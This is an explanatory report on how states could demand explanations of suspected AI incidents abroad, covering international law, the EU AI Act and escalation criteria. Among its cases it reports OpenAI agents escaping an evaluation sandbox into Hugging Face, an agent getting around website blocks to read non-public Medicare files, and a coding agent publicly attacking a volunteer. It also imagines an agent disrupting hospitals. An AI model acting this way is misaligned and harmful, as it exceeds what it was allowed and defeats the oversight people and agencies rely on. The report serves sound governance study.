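# How states can jointly demand an explanation of a suspected AI incident in another country

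## What it means to demand an explanation from another state

A request for clarification is a formal question that one state puts to another under an agreed procedure, and that the other is bound or expected to answer. Since the Cold War, governments have written such procedures into arms control, disarmament and security agreements, mostly to deal with suspicions, such as those raised by a factory with no obvious purpose or an unannounced troop movement. Artificial intelligence now creates the same need, because a system that a company runs in one country can do damage in several others, while the records that would explain the damage stay where the company keeps them.

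Any government can ask another a question, and the foreign ministry that receives it may reply, reply evasively or do nothing. Under a formal procedure, states commit in advance to answering. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans those weapons, requires a state that receives a request to answer within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt raised and an explanation of how the information resolves it. The commitment can also be purely political. The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency measures among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is not a treaty, but its participants expect a reply within 48 hours when one of them asks another about unusual troop activity.

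The requesting states are those that ask for an explanation, and the requested state is the one that must give it. A joint request comes from several states together, or from one state with the declared support of others. A sufficient response is one that fulfils the requested state's duty to explain, whether or not it removes all suspicion. If it had to remove all suspicion, a hostile government could prolong the duty indefinitely by remaining suspicious.

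An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm, or escapes the limits its operators set. This definition is broad, and others are in use. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a closed session in London in December 2025 at which 36 experts discussed the differences. Some definitions cover only proven harm to health, property or fundamental rights, while others include near misses and hazards. Some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that works as its makers intended. The broad definition is more practical for questions between states, because a government that suspects an incident abroad seldom knows how much harm there was, and to prove the harm first it would need the information it is asking for.

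### Request, notification, reporting, inspection, court

A request is one of five easily confused ways that facts about an incident can come out. They differ in who acts first, who has a duty, and what written record they produce.

| Route | Who acts first | Who is bound | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The state where the incident happened | That state, if it has accepted a standing duty to warn; otherwise nobody | A warning, often short and early |
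| Company incident reporting | The company | The company, towards a regulator | A report in the regulator's files |
| Request for clarification | The state that suspects something | The requested state | An explanation from the requested government |
| Inspection | A state that asks for one, or the inspecting body on its own schedule | The state that has agreed to admit inspectors | Findings by outsiders |
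| Court proceedings | The state that alleges a breach of law | Both states, if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction | A binding judgment |

A notification is a warning that a state gives before anyone asks, either voluntarily or under a standing duty. The standard example of such a duty is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments concluded within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation two days after the explosion, and Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that health law also requires a state to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or SARS. The paper proposes a similar short list of AI incidents that would go straight to international coordination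 without proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a developer's loss of control. Any such duty depends on the state knowing that an incident has happened and being willing to report it, even though it has the most reason to keep quiet.

The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable models, both provide for developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but neither makes those reports an answer to a foreign government. The thresholds for reporting are also high. Gomez and colleagues tested reporting criteria against ten incidents and found that both laws in most cases require harm to have occurred before a developer must report. SB 53 sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above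 $1 billion. They give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and does documented psychological harm, which would fall below the threshold. They also describe a difficulty that matters more between states. A developer may see its model do something dangerous but be unable to see the damage, because it happens on other people's machines.

A government that receives a request for clarification gathers the evidence, selects from it and writes the account itself. The weakness of a request is therefore that the explanation comes from the party under suspicion. Inspection yields better evidence because the people gathering it do not answer to that government. But it also requires the host to give up far more secrecy and sovereignty than a request does, so governments accept inspection in relatively few treaties and attach conditions when they do.

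Taking another state to court starts with an accusation. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it decides whether one of them broke the law. A state can instead ask for clarification without alleging a breach, and the other state can answer without admitting one. A state also has reason to ask before it retaliates. International law lets a wronged state take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty commitment to the wrongdoer, to make that state comply with its own obligations. These acts would otherwise be unlawful and only an actual breach justifies them, so a government that retaliates on suspicion alone and turns out to be mistaken has itself broken the law.

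### Parties, depositaries and secretariats

A state party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signing is usually not enough, because most treaties also require ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May of that year (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, to enter into force.

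A depositary looks after a treaty's paperwork. The depositary of the AI convention is the organisation's Secretary General, who receives the ratifications and tells the other states about each signature, declaration, amendment and withdrawal. A depositary can say who is bound and from what date, but the job does not include judging whether a party has complied with the treaty.

That takes a technical secretariat, a permanent international staff with the expertise and authority to collect evidence and assess compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with its own inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has only an implementation support unit, a small office that handles paperwork and meetings and has no power to assess compliance. A body called a secretariat may also lack this authority. Under the AI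 convention, the Council of Europe's secretariat would assist the conference of the parties, but bodies that each party sets up or designates at home would oversee compliance.

Where no such staff exists, governments rely on national technical means, their own ways of observing other states, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These worked well for arms control because missile silos are large and stay put. They are less promising for AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what a program inside it did at a particular time.

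### The present position

As of late November 2026, no treaty in force appears to oblige a government to explain a suspected AI incident to other governments. The Council of Europe's convention is the closest in subject, but even with its five ratifications it would not create that duty. Each party would report periodically on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The parties would exchange relevant information "as appropriate" and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No article entitles one party to ask another about a particular incident and get a reply. The convention excludes matters of national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

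The treaty also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use. Its clause on exchanging information still applies to that research, however, and expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. Under this clause, a party could share what went wrong in a company's test, but it would decide for itself whether sharing was appropriate.

Older treaties may cover some of the consequences of an AI incident. If an AI system caused a reactor accident that sent radiation across a border, the duty to notify would still apply. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the authorities of one party can ask those of another to preserve and hand over stored computer data. This data may be very useful, but it is evidence for a criminal investigation, not an account from the government itself. Apart from treaties, states owe each other due diligence, a duty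 to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states. How much explanation that duty requires is harder to determine.

Political initiatives multiplied in the autumn of 2026, nearly all of them about sharing information voluntarily. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders behind a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for, among other things, systems to share reports of serious safety incidents. The appeal is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Singapore's prime minister proposed an international incident-reporting pilot in October, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The United States and China are setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according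 to a speech by the US Treasury secretary reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In each case, the government or company that holds the information decides whether to share it. The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal go further by asking UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, but they leave its powers to later negotiation.

Binding rules do not look close. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He spoke at a summit in Barbados that did not aim to adopt a treaty, as Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* noted. Two days earlier, talks in Geneva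 on autonomous weapons had ended with a plan to work towards an accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it legally binding. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel in a forum where any state can block a decision.

### An invented case: the hospitals

In a hypothetical case, hospital networks in states B, C and D are disrupted. Network traffic suggests that the source is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction, which a private laboratory in state A is testing. The logs of what the agent did are in A, and A's government says it knows nothing.

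The agent in the story is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also describes how another OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Systems that Anthropic was evaluating also reached outside computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. All of this happened in testing, before the systems reached customers.

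A's denial may be honest. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and A may have no such law either. The laboratory may also be unaware of the harm, if it saw its agent behave oddly but never learned that hospitals were affected. The hospitals can describe the harm, and the laboratory can trace the cause. A's government has neither the hospitals' account nor the laboratory's records, but it is best placed to make the laboratory open those records.

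The other routes offer B, C and D little help. A cannot warn them of something it has not noticed. If A has a reporting law, the report goes to A's own regulator, and perhaps only after somebody has proved harm. Inspectors need A's consent, which A has not given. A court would require a breach of law, and so far the three governments have only a pattern of network traffic. They are left with asking for an explanation, which raises four questions. The first is whether the answer must come from A's government, which says it knows nothing, or from the laboratory, which is not party to any treaty. The second is what entitles B, C and D to ask, when someone elsewhere could have routed the traffic through A to throw suspicion on it. The third is what answer is enough. A might offer a flat denial, a two-page summary or the logs themselves, but the logs may contain trade secrets and reveal a lot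 about A's security. The fourth is who judges the answer if everyone competent to read the logs works for the laboratory, for A or for one of the states that complained.

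## Who owes the answer, the state or the company

A government that suspects an AI incident abroad can ask for an explanation from the government there or from the company that ran the system. The company usually knows more, but only the government has obligations to other states under international law. Arguably, those obligations already include giving an explanation, even without a treaty on AI. This argument is based mostly on one judgment, from a 1949 International Court of Justice case about a minefield.

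### The Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and considered it safe, so somebody must have laid the mines since. Albania denied laying them and said it did not know who had. In November British minesweepers swept the channel again without Albania's consent and found 22 more mines.

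Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, helped Yugoslavia lay them, or at least known about them. The Court never established who laid them, but by eleven votes to five it held Albania responsible, because nobody could have mined the channel without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one.

In reaching that result, the Court addressed Albania's claim that it did not know what had happened. It said that a state on whose territory an act contrary to international law has occurred "may be called upon to give an explanation", and cannot evade the request by replying that it does not know what happened or who did it. The state may also, up to a certain point, have to give details of how it used the means it had to find out.

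The Court added, however, that control over territory does not by itself show that a state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. Nor does it shift the burden of proof, so Britain still had to prove that Albania knew. But because Albania's control of the coast kept Britain from getting direct evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

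Some of that evidence came from Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely before the explosions, and its shore batteries had once fired towards British cruisers. Afterwards it protested about the British sweep but opened no investigation, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry. The rest came from naval experts appointed by the Court, who reported that lookouts at the normal shore posts would have noticed minelayers at work in ordinary weather.

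Britain defended the November sweep as a way of securing evidence, but the Court held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that broke into a foreign laboratory's servers to copy the logs would face the same objection. A state that may not collect the evidence itself therefore needs a way to ask for it.

### Applying the argument to AI

The argument for a general duty to explain has four steps:

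1. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.
2. Other states may not investigate on that territory without its consent, so it controls most of the evidence.
3. When such an act has occurred there, the injured state may therefore call on it to explain.
4. It cannot reply only that it knows nothing, and may have to say what it did to find out.

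The third step has the weakest legal basis. The Court mentioned explanation while discussing how Britain could prove what Albania knew. One can read the remark as recognising a separate duty to explain, or only as a warning that a state that explains nothing makes the case against it easier to prove. Either reading gives a government a legal reason to answer, but failing to answer is itself a breach only under the first.

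A state's knowledge is harder to prove for AI than it was for the minefield. Albania had soldiers on the shore, and experts could check what they would have seen. A government has no comparable view inside a private laboratory unless its law requires companies to report or admit inspectors. This gives states an incentive not to question their companies, because they can then plead ignorance more convincingly. The Court's later judgment in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river, partly addresses this problem. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them on public and private operators. On that reasoning, a government that had made no effort to supervise a dangerous industry could not rely on its ignorance. However, the case concerned a river treaty, and nobody has tested the reasoning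 on a software company.

A request also changes what the government knows. Once B, C and D have told A that an agent in its territory appears to be disrupting hospitals, A can no longer say that nobody warned it. If the disruption continues, A must look into it or risk knowingly allowing it. Sending a request is probably the best way to use the Corfu Channel rule for AI, since the requesting states need not prove what A knew before they wrote.

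Territory causes a different problem because the mines were in one place, whereas a laboratory in A may rent computers in E, and its agent may pass through machines in several other countries before reaching a hospital in B. E has the hardware and perhaps some network records. A has jurisdiction over the company, its staff and the logs of their instructions to the agent. Each state can truthfully answer part of the question and refer B to the other for the rest. B would do better to ask both at once, and to ask each only about records it can compel someone to produce.

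The argument also presupposes an act that violates another state's rights. Somebody laid the mines on purpose, but an AI agent may enter a foreign system without being told to. International law does not generally require intent for a breach, so there may be a breach even without an instruction. Which right the agent infringed matters more. France holds that any unauthorised penetration of its systems from abroad by a state violates its sovereignty, while Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations. If a private company did it, there may be no breach by any state, because these rules bind states, not companies. For such cases, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, applies the test of whether the act would have been unlawful if the territorial state had done it itself.

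The same lawyers set the threshold at serious adverse consequences, which need not include physical damage, so it would cover hospitals unable to admit patients even if no machine was damaged. A near miss would fall below the threshold, as would an agent that only copies a few harmless files. The general duty therefore covers fewer events than the definition of an AI incident, and a state worried about a near miss would need an agreed procedure to ask about it.

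### When the company's act counts as the state's

A state answers for its own conduct and, in a more limited way, for failing to control the conduct of others. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules on attribution, which determine whether an act counts as a state's own, and courts largely accept them. The acts of a ministry, an army or a state laboratory count, as do those of a private company that the law authorises to exercise governmental powers, such as running border checks. A company's acts also count if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the acts as its own.

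The test for control in this sense is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they committed them. By that standard, research grants, a defence contract or cheap electricity for a data centre would not make a laboratory's accident an act of the state.

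If an officer disobeys orders while acting as an officer, the act still counts as the state's, and it is hard to see why the same should not hold when a ministry's AI agent exceeds its instructions. The case is harder when the agent is run by a company under contract. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, unless it has effective control of what they do. A government could therefore say that it ordered a security test and that the contractor's agent went beyond it. That would itself be an explanation, and it could be checked against the contract and the logs.

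An act attributed to a state does not always breach its obligations. Some rules prohibit only carelessness, and lawyers disagree about how much care a state must take with automated systems that may use force. A state may also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. It loses that defence if it helped cause the event or accepted the risk, which makes the plea difficult for a government that released an agent it knew to be unpredictable. Another state may also be to blame. If an enemy of state B secretly corrupts the training data of state A's defence system and the system then attacks B, B will still ask A for an explanation first. A then has a strong reason to explain, since a detailed answer is its best defence.

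Most incidents at private laboratories will not be attributable to the state, so the government will owe only due diligence. If the government itself acted, another state can ask what it did and why. If a company acted alone, the other state has to ask what the government knew, when it knew it, what powers it had over the company and whether it used them. The government can answer these questions even if it has never seen the company's code.

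### Whether the duty is too vague to enforce

Critics have strong grounds for objecting to this use of due diligence. The duty has no deadline, set form or designated office to contact. "Reasonable care" and "up to a certain point" are so vague that almost any reply could satisfy them. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them online. In 2015, a UN group of experts listed it as one of eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Germany and Japan consider it law, but Britain, which won the Corfu Channel case, says that state practice has not yet established a specific rule of due diligence for cyberspace.

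An injured state also cannot expect a court to define the duty precisely. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it, so neither is likely to face a case about an AI incident unless it agrees or a treaty gives the Court jurisdiction. Even a judgment may not end the dispute quickly. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, and the two countries reached a settlement only in the 1990s.

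The usual reply is that even a vague standard has a clear minimum. Lawyers can disagree about how thorough an inquiry must be, but a government that receives a detailed warning and opens no inquiry has failed on any reading, just as Albania failed when it opened none while Greece was already investigating. Due diligence also depends on a state's capacity, and the countries with the largest AI companies have plenty. The UN experts added some detail to the standard in 2021. A state that suffers an incident should notify the state from which it appears to come. The second state should acknowledge the notice, which does not mean accepting its contents, and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether anyone has acted unlawfully.

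The reply is right about the minimum, but the duty is still too vague to serve as a working procedure. The Corfu Channel judgment does not specify how soon A must answer or in how much detail. It does give B, C and D a respectable ground for writing to A and for treating a bare claim of ignorance as incomplete. If they want an answer by a certain date, the states concerned have to agree on that date beforehand. Until then, it is often quicker to ask the company.

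### Asking the company: the Medicare portal

Australia took this route in 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, OpenAI's research team was using an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicines. When websites repeatedly blocked the agent, it looked for ways around the blocks and got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, the agency Services Australia's public portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files there and wrote files to an internal server.

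Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. It dates the access to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's security staff had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs that the company began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

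OpenAI then waited another four weeks, until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, to email the address where Services Australia takes public reports of security flaws. OpenAI wrote that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of program files and settings, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and it offered a briefing.

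Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the afternoon of the next day. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia, but the Australian government also caused some of the delay. Companies and governments need to know whom to contact when they want to report such an incident.

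Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, after telephoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called the delay and the choice of a public mailbox unacceptable. He set up a taskforce, sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI. Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such events.

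The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026), and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts before it spoke to those affected, but now thought it better to inform them early, even with incomplete information. He added that staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical counterparts, not ministers (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI had since alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

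Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The company had confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in ways their users did not intend. It was still working through about 50 petabytes of records. Other governments that wonder whether their systems were affected mostly have to wait for OpenAI to find out and tell them.

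On 10 November the government published its response to a review of the affair. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, one of which suggests a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. They did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The federal police had not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, Australia could hardly use the Budapest Convention to obtain OpenAI's data through the American authorities. Legislation should reach parliament in 2027. Until then, a company decides for itself whether to report an incident, as OpenAI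 and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

It is unclear whether Canberra also asked Washington for an explanation. Albanese met President Donald Trump in New York the day before announcing the incident there, and TVN24's *AI po raz pierwszy włamało się do rządowego systemu* reports that Albanese declined to say whether he had raised it. No formal request to the United States had become public by early December. Albanese may have raised the incident privately, as allies often do, or seen little point in doing so because the company was already cooperating.

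A request to Washington would have covered different questions. Nothing public suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's research, so due diligence is the relevant standard. That standard is a weak basis for a complaint about June, because OpenAI itself had not noticed what its agent had done and the files turned out to contain nothing very sensitive. There are better questions about the period from August. Did OpenAI tell any American authority before it told Australia? If so, did that authority consider warning Canberra? Has anyone outside the company checked its account of the other incidents? Australia's technicians could examine their own server for traces of the intrusion and compare what they found with OpenAI's email, but they had no similar way to check what the company knew and when.

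### The European Commission's power to ask

Australia relied on OpenAI's goodwill and its wish to do business there. The European Union has legal powers as well. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the Union must normally appoint a representative inside it. Article 91 allows the European Commission, the Union's executive, to require a provider to hand over the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to assess whether it complies.

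The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. These fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company that ignores the request risks the same. If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission issued its first binding requests that month.

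This comes close to what requesting states want, because the company must reply by a set date to a body that can punish a false answer. The Commission can also act for several governments together, since national supervisory authorities may ask it to use its powers when they need help with their tasks under the Act.

But as a regulator, the Commission can ask only about compliance with the Act. The rules on general-purpose models do not cover models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case ran on an internal model, so a similar intrusion into a European portal would invite a dispute about whether the Commission could ask for the logs. The Commission might argue that the incident bears on the risks of related models already on sale. Governments outside the Union cannot use this power. The Commission may share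 confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under agreements that keep it confidential.

### Where the company route fails

If the agent belongs to an army or an intelligence service, only the government can explain the incident. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A private contractor on such a project may have all the records but be unable to discuss them, because disclosing classified material is a crime.

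Secrecy laws can also stop an ordinary company from answering. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to help would have to ask Beijing first, so the foreign government would in effect be dealing with Beijing even if it had written only to the laboratory. In other countries, the company's own lawyers may advise against answering. Albanese wanted a full account from OpenAI while he was taking advice on whether the company had broken the law, and few firms would volunteer much when facing that risk.

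A country has less leverage over firms that do no business there. OpenAI sent a senior executive across the Pacific because it had customers in Australia and a reputation to repair. Australia's government was also trying to persuade AI companies to train models there, partly to gain more influence over them. A small laboratory with no customers, staff or assets in B can ignore B's letters without consequence, and a fine based on turnover means little if B cannot collect it. Poor countries and small markets will meet this problem most often. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may be willing to answer but unable to, because strangers ran the model on their own machines and only they have the logs.

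In all these cases the question goes back to a government, whose answer depends largely on what it can find out from its own companies. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would help once it is in force. The oversight bodies that each party designates would have to be independent and have the powers, expertise and resources for the job. Parties would also have to ensure that somebody monitors and documents the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a party must declare whether it will apply the convention's own principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The second option leaves it considerable freedom.

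The parties' duties to one another would still be much more limited than their duties to carry out the convention's aims. Each would decide for itself what information to share. Their conference could help settle a dispute amicably and recommend how to interpret the text, but it could not order anyone to produce records. According to the preamble, further agreements on specific issues are expected, so willing parties could add a procedure for clarification among themselves. Adding one to the convention itself would require every party to accept the amendment. If A, B, C and D had all joined, A would need an oversight body with adequate powers, and B could ask at the conference why that body had not examined the laboratory. Even if A then examined the laboratory, it could keep the findings to itself.

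## What counts as grounds for asking

Before B, C and D write to A about the hospitals, they need grounds that A and other governments will accept. A suspicion here means a belief, based on at least one fact the asking state can describe, that an AI incident may have happened under another state's jurisdiction. An allegation is a claim that the incident did happen, and often that the other state is to blame. Proof is evidence good enough to persuade a court or another neutral judge. B, C and D have a suspicion, because their hospitals stopped working and the traffic seems to come from A. If they announced that A's laboratory had attacked them, they would be making an allegation they could not yet defend.

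The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets a low standard for questions. A state may ask about any matter that it "believes" causes doubt about compliance or concern about a related matter that is ambiguous. Because the test is the asking state's belief, the other state cannot refuse to answer by arguing that the belief is wrong. The doubt must still relate to the Convention, which has a long list of prohibited activities. No AI treaty has a comparable list, so an AI procedure would have to name the events that states may ask about.

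### How high to set the bar

A high bar protects governments and companies from harassment. A rival could send repeated questions to learn how a laboratory works, to occupy its engineers or to make it look dangerous. Russia's 2022 allegations about Ukrainian laboratories show that a government can use a formal procedure for publicity. But when most of the evidence is inside the requested state, as in the hospital case, a high bar would prevent other states from asking, because they couldn't get the evidence needed to meet it.

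A simple calculation helps show how low the bar for asking can reasonably be. Let p be the probability that an incident took place, M the harm that a timely question would prevent, and C the harm that a needless question would cause. Asking is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + M). If M is twenty times C, a state should ask once the probability exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why a question needs much weaker grounds than an inspection or a sanction, which does far more harm when mistaken. The asking state should not set the bar alone, because it will tend to ask too readily. It suffers the harm of a missed incident, while the other state bears most of the harm of a needless question.

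### Eight criteria for an international response

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve attention abroad. They settled on these after comparing the EU's AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 with incident rules from health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields. An assessor takes the criteria in order and either escalates the incident to mobilise an international response, issues an alert to spread information or offer help, or discards the incident with no international response.

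| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was an AI system a cause? | Continue, even at low confidence | Discard, unless confidence is low |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Did the system give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did dangerous model weights escape without confirmed containment, or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop the system? | Escalate | Continue |
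| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | Assess them together | Assess it alone |
| 5a | Did harm occur in a recognised category? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic in any one category? | Escalate | Go to 6 |
| 6 | Does the spread across borders require international coordination? | Escalate | Go to 7 |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate | Go to 8 |
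| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

At step 4, two incidents count as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The window is about 60 days for incidents that involve similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, because such patterns take longer to notice. Step 5b uses a five-level scale on which level 4 is severe and level 5 is catastrophic. Step 6 can also end in an alert if harm is spreading abroad but is reversible and no other country needs to act to contain it.

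Step 7 uses D, the share of the earlier state of affairs that nobody can restore, which ranges from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. Assessors estimate D separately for halting the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the system and its data, and restoring social conditions such as public trust. If the developer cannot regain control, assessors set D at 1 for the repairs that depend on it. Nobody knows D in the first hours, so assessors start from the worst value consistent with the first reports and revise it later. The idea comes from environmental economics, where keeping options open is valuable when damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain. The same reasoning favours asking early, because a government can withdraw an unnecessary question, but the laboratory may delete its logs before a late one arrives.

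Gomez and colleagues chose to leave out intent. Assessors can rarely determine it at the start, and the international health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. It also makes sense not to require a showing of intent for requests for clarification, since a state that had to show it first could seldom make a request.

### Ten incidents and the missing data

Five of the ten incidents in their test ended in escalation. In one, a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The third was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated that some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.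 The last two were a Russian military intelligence influence campaign and a related effort to fill the web with false stories for AI models to learn from.

Two incidents ended in an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India, Israeli military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

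The criteria worked best for events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI system. Gradual harm was harder to classify, partly because the severity scale has no good measure for psychological distress. Gomez and colleagues give two different reasons why the Grok case escalated. In one passage, they attribute the escalation to the severity test, applied to all the images together. But in the detailed results, the combined severity is only 3, and the case escalates because it had spread to at least twelve jurisdictions.

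Two of the discarded cases are more troubling for requests for clarification. One is the ricin case, which ended at step 1 because nobody had confirmed that the suspect, a doctor, used AI. His ChatGPT history would have helped settle this, but only Indian investigators and OpenAI could have had it. A government without access to such evidence has good reason to ask, yet the case stops just when a question would be most useful. The paper raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status at this step, which would be a natural time to request clarification.

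The paper contradicts itself on military systems. Its rule says that step 2 excludes no field, yet in the test a military exclusion removed the targeting systems, which had the highest estimated severity of the ten. The paper suggests referring such cases elsewhere. Such an exclusion would be a serious defect in a procedure between governments, because no company can answer for an army's system.

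The researchers chose the incidents and judged the outcomes themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The test is therefore better evidence of which questions are hard to answer than of how accurate the criteria are.

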